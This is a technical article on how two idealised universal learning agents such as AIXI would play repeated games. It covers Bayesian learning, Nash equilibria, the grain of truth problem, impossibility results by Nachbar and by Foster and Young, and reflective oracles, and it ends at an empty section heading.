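# How two universal learning agents would interact: cooperation, bargaining, exploitation and collusion

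## Universal learners and games with simultaneous moves

A universal learner is an idealised agent that starts by assigning some probability to every environment in a very large class, typically all those a computer program could simulate, and learns from experience which one it is in. It acts to collect as much reward as possible. The standard example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as a mathematical definition of a maximally intelligent agent. No machine can run AIXI exactly, but researchers use it to work out what follows from learning and planning when computing power is no obstacle.

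Most of the theory treats one agent in an environment that only responds to it. The problem is harder when the environment contains a second learner of the same kind, because each agent must then predict another agent that is predicting it. Most of the concepts for this case come from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012), a review of the field's first ten years, includes the question of how AIXI would interact with another AIXI in a list of social questions, many of them essentially unexplored.

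### Actions, percepts and policies

An agent and its environment interact in cycles. In cycle t, the agent takes an action aₜ from a finite set and then receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a numerical reward rₜ. The history is the list of all earlier actions and percepts, from a₁e₁ to aₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁. A policy, which game theorists call a strategy, is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each percept after each history and the action that followed it. Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, pictures the agent and environment as two machines, each with a private work tape and each reading the tape on which the other writes. The environment can be complex and change over time, and a percept may depend on an action the agent took a thousand cycles earlier.

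Rewards can be rare. An agent learning chess might receive 1 for a win and 0 at every other moment, and if it cared only about the next reward it would play very badly. So the agent maximises a sum over the future. Hutter's original AIXI adds up the rewards of a long but finite life. For an agent that never stops, the sum may be infinite, and the usual remedy is discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, allow any sequence of weights with a finite total. In the simplest such sequence each weight is the previous one times a constant δ between 0 and 1, the discount factor. Multiplying the total by 1 − δ brings it back to the scale of a single round:

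V = (1 − δ)(r₁ + δr₂ + δ²r₃ + …)

A steady reward of 3 then has the value 3 for any δ. The discount factor δ measures the agent's patience. A reward ten rounds away keeps about 35 per cent of its weight when δ is 0.9 and about 0.1 per cent when δ is 0.5.

### How AIXI plans and learns

Suppose first that the agent knows its environment, meaning the probability μ of each percept. It can then plan backwards from the last cycle of its life. For each possible history before that cycle, it computes the average final reward for each action over the possible percepts, picks the action with the highest average, and records that average as the history's value. It then does the same one cycle earlier, adding the recorded value to the reward, and so on back to the present. This calculation, called expectimax, alternates between maximising over actions and averaging over percepts. It has to follow the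 order of events, since the agent will know today's percept when it chooses tomorrow's action but not when it chooses today's. The number of branches grows fast with the number of cycles, and with two actions and two percepts, looking eight cycles ahead means 4⁸ = 65,536 branches.

AIXI does not know its environment. In place of μ it uses a mixture, ξ, in which every candidate environment ν contributes its own prediction in proportion to its current weight w(ν):

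ξ(next percept) = Σ w(ν) · ν(next percept)

After each percept, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the candidate had given to that percept, then rescales the weights. A candidate that had ruled the percept out drops to zero for good. The starting weights favour simplicity: a program q that is ℓ(q) bits long starts with the weight 2^−ℓ(q), so a program ten bits shorter than another starts 1,024 times heavier. With the planning and the prior together, Hutter can write AIXI's action in cycle k of a life of m cycles in one line:

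aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ 2^−ℓ(q)

The maxima run over the actions from aₖ to aₘ, and the sums between them over the percepts from eₖ to eₘ. The last sum runs over all programs q that, when fed the actions, reproduce the whole sequence of percepts. AIXI learns because programs that have mispredicted drop out of the last sum, not through a separate learning step.

The case for this mixture rests on a theorem by Ray Solomonoff. Suppose a computable source μ generates a sequence of zeros and ones, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program for that source. As Hutter states the theorem, the mixture's expected squared prediction errors, summed over all time, stay below ½ ln 2 · K(μ), up to an additive constant. For a source of 1,000 bits that is about 347, and because the total is finite, the errors must converge to zero. The same convergence holds when the environment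 reacts to the agent, but only along the history the agent actually experiences. The mixture can stay wrong forever about actions the agent never tries. Good prediction therefore does not guarantee good action, and Hutter shows that no universal agent can reach the best possible average reward in every environment.

AIXI is limit computable, so a program can approximate its choices ever more closely, but there is no general way to tell when the approximation is close enough. For experiments, AIξ keeps the same design but uses a class of environments small enough for a computer to handle. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, built a version for games between two players with two moves each. Each of its hypotheses describes an opponent whose chance of making either move depends only on the pair of moves in the previous round. With a uniform prior over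 such opponents, the prediction reduces to Laplace's rule. If a given pair of moves has come up N times and the opponent cooperated in the next round n of those times, the probability that it cooperates the next time is (n + 1)/(N + 2). After three defections out of three, that is 1/5. Poland and Hutter mostly had AIξ plan eight rounds ahead. They concede that the class is not truly universal, but they expect, without proof, that AIξ gives a good indication of how a true universal learner would play.

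### A second agent inside the environment

Adding another agent requires few new definitions. Leike and colleagues start from a multi-agent environment σ, which takes one action from each agent and returns one percept to each. Agent i sees only its own actions and percepts. To agent i, σ and the other agents' policies together behave like one ordinary environment, with a definite probability for each percept after each history. This is the agent's subjective environment, σᵢ. Leike and colleagues compute it by combining σ with the other agents' policies and summing over everything that agent i does not observe.

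Suppose two agents each show a coin, heads or tails, and the first receives a reward of 4 if the coins match and 0 if they differ. If the second agent always shows the side that the first agent showed in the previous round, the first agent's subjective environment gives a reward of 4 for repeating the last action and 0 for changing it. A learner could master this simple environment without ever forming the idea of an opponent. If the second agent instead shows the opposite of the first agent's previous coin, the environment rewards change.

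Each agent's policy is part of the other's subjective environment, so when both are learning, the environment each one faces changes as the other's beliefs change. Many practical learning methods assume that the environment stays the same. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) argues that this assumption is why those methods do poorly when agents' interests partly conflict. A universal learner does not make this assumption, because its hypotheses cover whole histories. It can consider "the other player will copy me for fifty rounds and then stop" as well as "the other player always copies me", and the first hypothesis is only slightly longer to write down.

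How much such a learner knows about the other players is a modelling choice. One option is to give it separate beliefs about the game and about the other players' strategies. The more general option is a single mixture over subjective environments, which does not separate opponents from the rest of the world. AIXI uses this second option, as does *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025). If the game and the other policies are computable, the subjective environment is computable too, and AIXI's prior covers it, but another AIXI is not computable. Whether a learner's prior can have a grain of truth about an equally powerful agent, meaning that it gives positive probability to what that agent actually does, is a separate problem. AIξ has a smaller version of this problem, because its hypotheses describe opponents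 who look back one round, while its own play depends on counts from the entire history.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) applies the definition of the subjective environment to a newer kind of universal agent. It again requires each agent's predictor to have a grain of truth about the environment that the other agents create.

### Simultaneous and alternating moves

In a game with simultaneous moves, neither player knows the other's current move when choosing. Write yₜ for the learner's move in round t and xₜ for the other player's. Poland and Hutter put the condition like this:

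μ(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁, y₁…yₜ) = μ(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

The two sides of the equation differ only in the learner's current move, yₜ, so the probability of xₜ does not depend on yₜ. It may depend on any earlier move. The reward of round t may depend on both current moves, because the condition restricts only the other player's move.

Two moves are simultaneous in the game-theoretic sense if each agent chooses without seeing the other's move, even if they choose at different times. Sealed bids meet this condition even when the bidders submit them an hour apart. In AIXI's basic cycle the agent acts first and the environment responds, but Hutter points out that one can simulate simultaneity by withholding the agent's action from the environment until the environment has responded. The multi-agent formalism builds the condition in, since each agent's policy depends only on that agent's own past, and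 the probability of a pair of current moves, given those pasts, is the product of the two policies' probabilities.

Hutter's analysis of games concerns those with alternating moves, such as chess. Player one moves, player two sees the move and replies, and after n rounds the final position has a value that player one wants high and player two wants low. The best strategy for both is minimax, which means choosing the move whose worst consequence is least bad, assuming both players keep choosing this way to the end. In AIXI-style planning, a minimax opponent has one reply to each move, with probability 1, so each average over percepts reduces to a single term, and an agent that knows it faces such an opponent plays minimax itself.

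An agent that has to learn chess from the results of its games would lose at first. Hutter expects it to learn the legal moves first, then the losing positions, and finally the aim of the game, though he calls the argument informal. He adds that minimax is the best strategy only against an opponent who makes no mistakes. A learner that notices a recurring weakness in its opponent can do better by exploiting it.

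In the game of coins, the matching player earns 0 if it has to show first, because the other player sees the coin and shows the opposite side. If the matcher shows second, it earns 4. When both show at once, any fixed choice by the matcher still guarantees only 0, but a fair coin toss earns 4 × ½ = 2 on average against every possible opponent. Randomizing helps because it keeps the current move hidden, which isn't possible in chess, where the opponent sees each move before replying.

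When moves are simultaneous, AIξ must also plan without knowing the other player's current move. It works through its tree once for each move the other player might be making and weights the results by its prediction. Suppose the matcher gives heads a probability of 0.6. Showing heads then earns 2.4 on average and showing tails 1.6, so it shows heads. It would still show heads every time at 0.51, and it is indifferent only at exactly one half. An agent that maximises expected reward therefore never gains by randomising against a fixed belief. AIXI takes the best action and can settle ties by a fixed rule, so it never randomises. The reason to randomise is that the other player may learn to predict a deterministic matcher, and can then beat it in every round. Wyeth and colleagues find it surprising that Bayesian players, who are not required to randomise, can still converge to play in which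 randomising is essential.

### Five games

Poland and Hutter tested their learners on five games that together cover most of the ways two agents' interests can agree or clash. Each game has two players, two moves and payoffs from 0 to 4. In three of the games, the moves are called "defect" and "cooperate". The table gives the row player's payoffs, and the column player's are the same with the roles exchanged.

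| Game | Both defect | Row player alone defects | Row player alone cooperates | Both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Stag hunt | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Chicken | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two accomplices separately. Each can cooperate with the other by keeping quiet, or defect by blaming the other. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both are better off if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

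The stag hunt is a problem of trust. Two hunters who work together catch a stag, but a hunter who doubts the other can chase rabbits alone, and a hunter who tries for the stag alone gets nothing. Against a partner who picks a move at random, hunting rabbits has an average payoff of (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5, while hunting the stag has an average payoff of (0 + 4)/2 = 2. Hunting the stag has the higher average payoff only if the partner cooperates with a probability above 2/3.

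Poland and Hutter explain the game of chicken with the example of two co-authors, each hoping that the other will write the paper. If neither works, there is no paper and neither earns anything. If only one works, that author earns 1 and the other earns 4. If both work, each earns 2. The best even-handed arrangement is to take turns, which gives each player an average of (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5.

The remaining two games have no cooperative move as such. In the battle of the sexes, a couple wants to spend the evening together, but she prefers the theatre and he prefers the pub. If they go to the same place, the one who prefers it gets 4 and the other gets 2. If they go to different places, both get 0. Taking turns between the two places gives each an average of 3. Matching pennies is the game of coins with both payoffs specified. The matching player gets 4 if the coins agree, the other player gets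 4 if they differ, and the loser gets 0, so each player can gain only at the other's expense.

### Best responses and equilibrium

A best response is a policy that earns as much as possible against the other agents' actual policies. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best response to both cooperation, where it earns 4 instead of 3, and defection, where it earns 1 instead of 0. In the terms used above, a best response is an optimal policy in the agent's subjective environment.

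A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. One round of the prisoner's dilemma has a single equilibrium, mutual defection, which gives each player 1 although both could have got 3. The stag hunt has one equilibrium in which both cooperate (each gets 4, and would get 3 by switching alone) and another in which both defect (each gets 2, and would get 0 by switching alone). Chicken has two equilibria in which one player defects and the other cooperates, since switching alone would take the defector from 4 to 2 and the cooperator from 1 to 0. Each player prefers the equilibrium in which it is the defector. The battle of the sexes also has two equilibria, one at the theatre and one at the pub, and each player prefers a different one. The stag hunt, chicken and the battle of the sexes each have a further equilibrium in which both players randomise.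 In chicken, each player then cooperates one time in three, for an average payoff of only 4/3. The only equilibrium in matching pennies is for both players to toss fair coins, which gives each an average of 2.

Learners approach the truth without quite reaching it, so theorems about them usually establish only an ε-Nash equilibrium. This means that no agent could gain more than ε by changing its policy alone. For example, if the matcher in matching pennies shows heads 55 per cent of the time and the other player tosses a fair coin, the other player earns 2 but could earn 4 × 0.55 = 2.2 by always showing tails. The matcher cannot gain by changing its policy, because every policy earns 2 against a fair coin. The pair is therefore an ε-Nash equilibrium for ε = 0.25 but not for ε = 0.1. Leike and colleagues apply the same test after each history, comparing the value of an agent's policy with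 the best value attainable in its subjective environment from that point on.

All these comparisons hold the other player's move fixed while varying one's own. In the prisoner's dilemma, let p be the probability that the other player cooperates. Defecting earns an expected 1 + 3p and cooperating earns 3p, so defecting is better by 1 for every p. A decoupled agent, which treats its own choices as carrying no information about the other agents' policies, therefore defects. AIXI is decoupled in this sense.

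Meulemans and colleagues object that players who move simultaneously can't influence each other's choices but may still be similar. If the other player is an exact copy of the agent, in the same position, it will make the same choice, so either both get 3 or both get 1. They propose an embedded agent, which forms beliefs about a whole universe that includes itself and so can treat its own action as evidence about what similar agents will do. Such an agent cooperates with its copy even in a single round. Whether this is rational is an old dispute between causal decision theory, which counts only what an action brings about, and evidential decision theory, which counts everything the action would be evidence for.

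### Repetition and tit for tat

In a repeated game, the players face the same small game round after round, and each sees the other's past moves. A player can therefore use a policy that rewards or punishes the other for those moves. The most famous such policy is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

Against tit for tat in the prisoner's dilemma, steady cooperation earns 3 in every round, so its value is 3. Steady defection earns 4 in the first round and 1 in every later round, so its value is 4(1 − δ) + δ = 4 − 3δ, or 1.3 with a discount factor of δ = 0.9. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on, so its value is 4/(1 + δ), or about 2.1 at the same discount factor. Cooperation beats both when δ exceeds 1/3. Two players who both use tit for tat are then in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game,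 although cooperating is never a best response in a single round.

Stricter variants of tit for tat require more patience. "Two tit for tat", in Poland and Hutter's experiments, defects at first and cooperates only after two cooperative moves in a row. A player must therefore cooperate for two rounds at a reward of 0 before it starts receiving 3 per round. This gives a discounted average reward of 3δ², compared with 1 for steady defection, so cooperating is better only if δ is above about 0.58. For "three tit for tat" the threshold is about 0.69. A learner that does not look far enough ahead may never discover that cooperating is worthwhile.

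Mutual defection is still an equilibrium when the game is repeated. If both players defect in every round regardless of what has happened, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, because cooperating against a defector earns 0 instead of 1. For patient players, mutual tit for tat is also an equilibrium, and it gives each player 3 per round instead of 1.

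## Can a learner's prior include the other learner?

Two learners who meet in a repeated game start with beliefs about each other and revise them as they play. For learners who use Bayes' rule, the best-known condition under which this leads to an equilibrium is the grain of truth, which requires each agent's prior to give positive probability, however small, to the policy that the other agent actually uses.

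The condition is hard to meet because the other agent's policy is itself a best response to beliefs. Suppose both agents spread their beliefs over the same class of policies. If the best response one agent picks lies outside that class, the other agent has ruled it out from the start. The grain of truth problem is to find a reasonably large class that contains the best responses to beliefs over that same class. Leike and colleagues note that it is question 5j in Hutter's 2009 list of open problems.

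Wyeth and colleagues point out a trivial solution, in which the class contains only the policies of a single Nash equilibrium. The agents' beliefs are then correct from the start, so they have nothing to learn.

### From a grain of truth to equilibrium

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) proved that Bayesian players learn to predict each other if their beliefs are compatible with the policies they actually use, and that their play then comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium.

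An agent's belief about the other agent is a weighted average of policies. If the true policy has weight w, the average gives every sequence of the other agent's moves at least w times its true probability. With w = 1/1000, the agent can underestimate the probability of the other agent's moves by at most a factor of 1,000, however long the game lasts.

This limits the number of bad forecasts, because each one lowers, on average, the agent's probability for the history relative to the true probability. In a two-move game with w = 1/1000, the expected number of rounds in which the forecast is off by 0.1 or more is at most ln(1000)/(2 × 0.1²), or about 345. Solomonoff's bound on prediction errors works the same way.

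David Blackwell and Lester Dubins had proved a stronger result in 1962. With probability 1, the agent's probabilities for the whole future, not just the next round, converge to the true ones, which is known as merging. A patient agent needs merging because it has to compare plans that run over many rounds, although discounting limits how far ahead it has to look. At a discount factor of 0.9, rounds after the next 44 carry less than 1 per cent of the total weight. If the other agent randomises, merging means learning the odds of each action, not which action it will take.

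Once an agent's beliefs have nearly merged with the truth, a best response to those beliefs should be nearly a best response to the other agent's true policy. But an agent learns only about situations that arise. Two agents may defect forever because each believes the other would never go back to cooperating, and they won't find out whether that is true unless one of them tries cooperating. Their policies then need not form an ε-Nash equilibrium, since one of them might gain a lot by cooperating for a round or two.

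Kalai and Lehrer's conclusion is therefore about play, whose probabilities from some round on are close to those in some ε-Nash equilibrium. The two agents in the example play exactly as two unconditional defectors would, and unconditional defection by both is an equilibrium. With two players, one can construct the matching equilibrium by keeping each agent's moves along the actual path of play and replacing its reactions to moves that never occur with the reactions the other agent expects.

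The theorem requires a repeated game in which each player knows its own payoffs and everyone sees all the moves after each round. Each player must hold independent beliefs about the other players, which matters only when there are three or more players, and must maximise its expected discounted reward given those beliefs. Players don't need to know each other's payoffs. Wyeth and colleagues add that players don't need to know that the others are Bayesian either, which corrects a claim in the earlier paper by Leike and colleagues. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players approach.

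### A class that contains its own best responses

Kalai and Lehrer's example of a grain of truth is a class of policies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The policy gₜ cooperates until round t or until the other player defects, then defects for ever. The policy g∞ is the same but without the round limit, so it never defects first. Game theorists call these trigger policies, because a single defection triggers permanent punishment.

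Consider an agent who believes that the other uses one of these policies. Suppose nobody has defected yet, and that in each round the other agent has the same probability h of defecting first. With the payoffs of section 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, a single round has a weight of 0.1 and everything after it a weight of 0.9. As soon as either agent defects, both earn 1 in every later round. If the agent defects now, it earns 4 with probability 1 − h and 1 with probability h, so the value is

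V(defect) = 0.1 × (4(1 − h) + h) + 0.9 = 1.3 − 0.3h

If it instead cooperates until the other defects, then with probability 1 − h it earns 3 and is back in the same situation, and with probability h it earns 0 now and 1 from then on:

V(cooperate) = (1 − h)(0.3 + 0.9 V(cooperate)) + 0.9h

Solving gives V(cooperate) = (0.3 + 0.6h)/(0.1 + 0.9h). This exceeds V(defect) when 2.7h² − 5.4h + 1.7 > 0, which holds for probabilities h below about 0.39. Cooperating is worth 1.50 and defecting 1.24 at h = 0.2, compared with 1.09 and 1.15 at h = 0.5.

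A constant h simplifies the calculation, but an agent that always uses it has no grain of truth about a partner who never defects first. If the risk of defection is 20 per cent in every round, the probability of endless cooperation is zero. Two agents with this belief would cooperate for ever, each still expecting the other to defect with 20 per cent probability in every round. If an agent instead gives g∞ a weight of one half and spreads the other half over the remaining policies in the proportions that a constant 20 per cent risk implies, h starts at 10 per cent and falls to about 0.2 per cent after 20 rounds of cooperation.

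The best response to any such belief is again a trigger policy. After a defection, every policy in the class defects forever, so the agent expects defection and does best by defecting too, earning 1 instead of 0. Before any defection, the only possible history is that both agents have always cooperated. The agent therefore only has to choose the first round in which it will defect, if any, and each choice corresponds to one of the policies gₜ or to g∞. For example, an agent that is almost sure the other will defect in round 10 does best by defecting in round 9.

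If both agents give positive weight to every policy in the class, each has a grain of truth about the other, whatever the exact weights. According to Leike and colleagues, either both agents then cooperate for ever, or after some finite time both defect for ever. Both outcomes are equilibrium play, and the agents' priors determine which one occurs.

### Why enlarging the class doesn't solve the problem

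The trigger policies are a very small class that leaves out tit for tat, and Leike and colleagues note that adding it breaks the grain of truth. An example with only two possible opponents shows why. Suppose an agent believes with probability 0.8 that the other uses g₂, which cooperates in round 1 and then defects for good, and with probability 0.2 that it uses tit for tat. The agent's best plan is to cooperate in round 1, defect in round 2 and then check what the other did in round 2. If the other defected, it must be using g₂, and the agent keeps defecting. If the other cooperated, it must be using tit for tat, and the agent goes back to cooperating, getting a payoff of 0 in one round.

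This plan has a value of about 1.53. The best policy in the enlarged class cooperates until the other agent defects, and has a value of 1.49. The plan is not in the class because it can defect first and cooperate later, while trigger policies never cooperate again after a defection and tit for tat never defects first.

One can add this plan to the class, but each agent's beliefs then have to cover it too. That may change the agent's best response again, and the new best response may not be in the class. Leike and colleagues write that "a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment".

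The same gap appears in the matching pennies example that introduces the problem in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003). Each player believes that the other tosses the same biased coin in every round and is unsure only about the bias. These beliefs cover every possible bias, and a player who really faced such a coin would learn its bias. Suppose the matcher started with a uniform prior over the bias and the other player has shown heads in 6 of 10 rounds. Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 7/12 in the next round, so the matcher shows heads for certain. Each reward-maximising player shows heads for certain in some rounds and tails for certain in others, depending on the history, so neither behaves like the coin that the other believes in. Nachbar compares this to each player being sure that the other is less sophisticated.

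Even if the players consider opponents with longer memories, their priors leave out the other learner. To learn which of many such opponents it faces, a player needs a policy that keeps track of more than any of those opponents does. AIξ has the same problem.

The other extreme is the class of all policies, but no learner can learn to predict every policy in it. For any rule that forecasts the next move from the history, Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, constructs an opponent that plays Left whenever the rule gives Left a probability of one half or less, and Right otherwise. The forecast is then wrong by at least one half in every round. The class is also uncountable, so no prior can give positive weight to every policy in it.

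### Why AIXI has no grain of truth about another AIXI

AIXI's prior covers everything computable, a class that lies between these extremes. The class is large enough for almost any other purpose, but it does not include an environment that contains a second AIXI. For any computable forecasting rule, there is a computable opponent that runs the rule and does the opposite of what it forecasts. A learner that can predict every computable opponent therefore cannot be computable itself. AIXI can predict every computable opponent, so its forecasts are not computable, and neither, in general, are the actions it bases on them.

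A larger prior recreates the problem for more powerful agents. Suppose both agents have a device that can determine whether any given program will ever halt, and their priors cover every policy that a program with this device can carry out. For any forecasting rule that uses the device, an opponent with the same device can still do the opposite of what the rule predicts. A learner that could predict all these opponents would need a more powerful device, and its own policy would again be outside the class its prior covers.

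Two AIXIs could still learn to predict each other even though their priors lack a grain of truth, because the condition in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem is sufficient but not necessary. If both happened to defect in every round of a prisoner's dilemma, each would see a sequence that a very short program can produce, and would soon predict it. But there is no general guarantee, and it is hard to work out what the two agents would do in games where good play is less simple.

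### Nachbar's impossibility result

Nachbar asked whether any reasonable class could avoid the problem, and found four properties that no class can combine in a large set of games. As Wyeth and colleagues summarise them, they are:

- Learnability. Whichever policies from the class the agents use, each learns to predict the other's moves.
- Caution and symmetry. If the class contains a policy, it also contains simple variants of it, such as the same policy with the names of the moves exchanged. The rule for choosing the class is the same for both players.
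- Purity. For every policy in the class that randomises, the class also contains a deterministic policy whose every move has more than some fixed minimum probability under the randomising one.
- Consistency. Each agent has a best response, or nearly a best response, within the class.

Matching pennies shows how the properties conflict. For any deterministic policy s that the matcher uses, its opponent could use what Nachbar calls an "evil twin" of s, which works out from the history which side s will show next and shows the other. Against the twin, the matcher earns 0 in every round, while tossing a fair coin would earn it 2 on average. If the matcher learned to predict the twin, it would see that s was a bad choice, so s can be a best response only if the matcher's beliefs prevent it from learning this. But the twin is s with a few lines of code added, so caution and symmetry put it in the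 opponent's class, and learnability then requires the matcher to be able to predict it. Therefore, no deterministic policy in the class can be a best response.

Randomising doesn't avoid this problem. If a randomising policy is a best response to some belief, so is every deterministic policy it mixes. By purity, at least one of these is in the class, and the argument above rules it out.

The argument applies only to games in which being predictable can lower a player's payoff. In Wyeth and colleagues' version, the game must have no move that is at least as good as every other whatever the other player does, and the most a player can guarantee with a fixed move must be less than the lowest payoff the other player can hold it to. These two amounts are 0 and 2 in matching pennies, and 0 and 4/3 in the battle of the sexes. They are equal in the stag hunt and in chicken, but Nachbar has a separate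 result for sufficiently impatient players that covers these games. The result does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is always better.

In the later paper, Nachbar extends the result to agents who randomise and only approximately maximise their reward, so relaxing the requirements on the agents in this way does not avoid the problem. He also reports an earlier result about the class of all policies that a computer with access to random numbers can carry out, which is close to the class that AIXI considers. For very impatient players, this class does not contain its own best responses.

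Nachbar sees this as a problem for the idea that learning explains equilibrium. Two players can both maximise their reward and learn to predict each other, since players in a Nash equilibrium do both, but only if their priors fit each other in advance. Much of the coordination that equilibrium requires is then in place before the game begins. He claims only that cautious players can fail to learn, not that they must or that failure is likely.

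### Foster and Young's impossibility result

Nachbar's result depends on what the agents' beliefs can cover. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, put no restriction on the agents' priors, and their agents need not even use Bayes' rule. Their premises concern the game, the agents' information and their rationality:

- Two players repeat a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and every equilibrium of the single round requires both to randomise over all their moves. Matching pennies is an example.
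- Before play begins, chance adds a small amount to each payoff, drawn once from a continuous range. The players know the odds of these amounts, but each sees only its own payoffs.
- Each player forecasts the other's behaviour from past moves alone.
- Each player maximises its expected discounted reward exactly, with any discount factor below 1.

If the added amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never comes close to a Nash equilibrium. Foster and Young count a player as learning to predict if the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the true ones goes to zero, which allows occasional bad forecasts.

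The argument is easiest for players who care only about the current round. Suppose the random draw gives the matcher 4.03 for two heads and 3.98 for two tails, and a mismatch pays exactly 0. The matcher is willing to randomise only if it thinks the other player will show heads with probability exactly 3.98/8.01, or about 0.497. But after any given number of rounds, there are only finitely many possible histories, and so finitely many possible forecasts. Because the payoffs are drawn from a continuous range, the probability that one of these forecasts exactly equals the required value is zero. The matcher therefore always prefers one side of the coin, and by the same argument so does the other player. Both moves are then certain, and good forecasters would be nearly certain of them. But one player always loses in matching pennies, and it would have shown the other side if it had expected to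 lose, so it cannot have forecast well.

The case of patient players needs a further argument, because they might instead follow a predictable pattern of rewards and punishments. Either player can secure about 2 per round by tossing a fair coin, and their payoffs add up to about 4, so if both forecast well, neither can expect much more than 2. But a player who was nearly certain of the other's next move could take 4 in that round and toss coins from then on, for a discounted average of 2.2 per round at a discount factor of 0.9. So if both players forecast well, both must randomise for many rounds in a row. Foster and Young prove that the payoffs for which such randomising is optimal have a total probability of zero.

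They have a weaker result for other kinds of games. If normally distributed noise changes the payoffs of any finite game, there is a positive probability that some player never learns to predict the others. That probability may be very small, because the argument relies on the noise turning the game into something like matching pennies.

If each player in matching pennies responds to how often the other has shown heads so far, the overall frequencies of heads and tails approach those of the equilibrium. An observer might therefore not notice that the players choose a definite side almost every time instead of randomizing, and that they don't learn to predict each other's next move.

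### Which premise to give up

Any class with a grain of truth for games like matching pennies must lack one of Nachbar's properties. Giving up consistency would defeat the goal. The class could lack caution or symmetry instead, but then an agent could learn to predict a policy and yet never learn to predict a trivial variant of it.

Norman (2022) argues that learnability is a stronger condition than convergence to equilibrium requires, because the agents only have to be able to learn each other's optimal play, not every policy in the class. Under this weaker requirement, he finds that consistency is possible in many of the games that Nachbar's result covers, including coordination games, in which players gain by matching each other's choices. This helps with the stag hunt but leaves matching pennies unresolved.

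A more radical option is to give up complete hypotheses. *Fixed points in mortal population games*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, suggests infra-Bayesianism as a possible solution. Infra-Bayesianism is a variant of Bayesian learning in which an agent can work with partial models.

Foster and Young's result is less restrictive because it depends on exact maximisation. Their argument does not apply to an agent that also randomises when two moves are only nearly equal in value. Restricting payoffs to numbers that a computer can calculate also avoids the result, because there are then only countably many possible games and the payoffs cannot be drawn at random from a continuous range.

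The solution by Leike and colleagues, which Wyeth and colleagues later completed, keeps learnability, caution, symmetry and consistency but drops purity. Their class contains every computable policy, and its policies can also consult a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. Some randomising policies in this class have no deterministic counterpart there. Wyeth and colleagues avoid Foster and Young's result by allowing only countably many games. The oracle can also make two moves exactly equal in value, so agents that maximise exactly can still randomise between them without losing value.

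## Reflective oracles and convergence to equilibrium

Two AIXIs each assign the other zero weight, and giving both a more powerful computer only recreates the problem at a higher level of computing power. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, call this "a pretty fundamental flaw" in the theory, because real agents meet others as powerful as themselves. A reflective oracle removes the flaw by letting each agent's program query it about the other's program instead of running that program, and by randomizing some of its answers.

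### A device for programs that consult the same device

Suppose two programs play matching pennies and each has the other's source code. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, the first program runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on without end, so neither ever chooses heads or tails.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, proposed a device that avoids this loop. A question to it consists of a program T, an input x and a fraction p, and it asks whether T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p. The program may toss coins, and it may consult the same oracle. The oracle answers 1 for yes and 0 for no. In the version that Leike and colleagues use, an oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every question:

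- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1 for certain.
- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle answers 0 for certain.

If T always outputs either 0 or 1, the only case left is a tie, in which T outputs 1 with probability exactly p. The oracle may then give either answer, or choose at random with any odds. Each answer is drawn independently, even when a question is repeated. One can picture the oracle as an infinite table that lists, for each question, the probability of the answer 1.

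A program can obtain its own source code, so it can query the oracle on whether it will output 1 with probability greater than ½, and then output the opposite of the answer. A deterministic oracle would always be wrong about this program. Now let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is below ½, the program outputs 1 more than half the time, and the first condition requires q = 1, a contradiction. If q is above ½, the second condition requires q = 0, also a contradiction. So q must be ½. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and the oracle is allowed to randomize its answer because the probability equals the threshold. A program that does the same with a threshold of 0.7 forces the oracle to answer 1 with probability 0.3.

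This settles one entry, but all the entries have to be consistent at once. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that such a table exists. Any proposed table determines how every program would behave if it consulted that table, and this behaviour determines which tables would describe it correctly. The theorem guarantees that at least one table correctly describes the behaviour it produces. For suitable finite sets of questions, they also construct an ordinary game whose Nash equilibria give the oracle's answers, so finding an oracle and finding an equilibrium are closely related problems.

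The oracle also handles programs that may run forever. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and never stops with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer 1 for every p below 0.5 and 0 for every p above 0.7. In the stricter version that Fallenstein and colleagues and Wyeth and colleagues use, the answers switch at a single cutoff between these values, say 0.6. A program can close in on the cutoff by repeated halving, getting the answers 1 at ½, 0 at ¾, 0 at ⅝, 1 at 9/16 and so on. Treating the cutoff as T's probability of outputting 1 divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs. With the oracle, every program on the list therefore yields proper probabilities, even though no program can sort the programs that halt from those that don't.

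### How each agent comes to be in the other's prior

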